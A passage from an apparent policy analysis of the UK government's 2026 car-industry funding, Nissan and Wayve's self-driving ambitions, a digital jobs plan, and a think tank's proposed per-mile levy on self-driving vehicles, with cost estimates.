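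The new government's first car-industry package came on 10 August. Jervis's *EVs and autonomous car production gets £130m Govt cash boost* valued it at £130 million, split equally between government and industry. Auto Express credited Burnham with the package in a headline on the same story. The money came from Drive35, a £4 billion programme started by Starmer's government, so Burnham was continuing an existing policy. The government's £65 million is less than 2% of that programme.

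Most of the state's share, £50 million, was for scaling up electric vehicle production, according to *Government to inject millions into electric vehicle firms despite mandate backlash* (Grice, 2026). The department said its funding would support 1,800 jobs, which works out at about £36,000 of public money per job. "Support" can include jobs that already exist. The recipients included Nissan, whose project concerns self-driving cars, and a consortium led by Bentley.

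Nissan's award fits the memorandum's manufacturing aims more closely than the rest of the package does, because Nissan is a Wayve customer and builds cars in Britain. If its project uses Wayve's software, the money could help put that software in British-built cars. But Nissan could equally use the money to develop its own technology, and the memorandum did not entitle either company to the funds.

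The government published a Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan in October. According to techUK, it aims to open up more routes into digital careers, especially for young people. That could help Wayve hire programmers. In the memorandum, though, the department had promised to work on training for more specialised fields, including safety engineering and systems integration. A general digital course would not be enough for someone who checks the safety of a self-driving car, because they have to understand brakes and steering as well as software.

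In September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, proposed a levy on self-driving vehicles to limit congestion and replace some of the £27 billion a year that fuel duty raises. JawaPos reported that the think tank wants the levy to start before there are enough owners to resist it, and estimates that it could raise up to £47 billion a year by 2050. Sarah Gates, a Wayve vice-president, replied that a tax at this stage would undermine the government's growth agenda and punish some of Britain's most promising innovators.

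The think tank put the social cost of congestion at about 88p a mile. A levy at that rate would cost Wayve about £480,000 a year if its 15 London cars each drove 100 miles a day. That is small for a company that has just raised more than $1 billion, but the levy would add almost £9 to a ten-mile ride and could cancel much of the saving from not paying a driver. Starting with a low rate and announcing increases well in advance would address part of Gates's objection and still put the tax in place before most people own a self-driving car.
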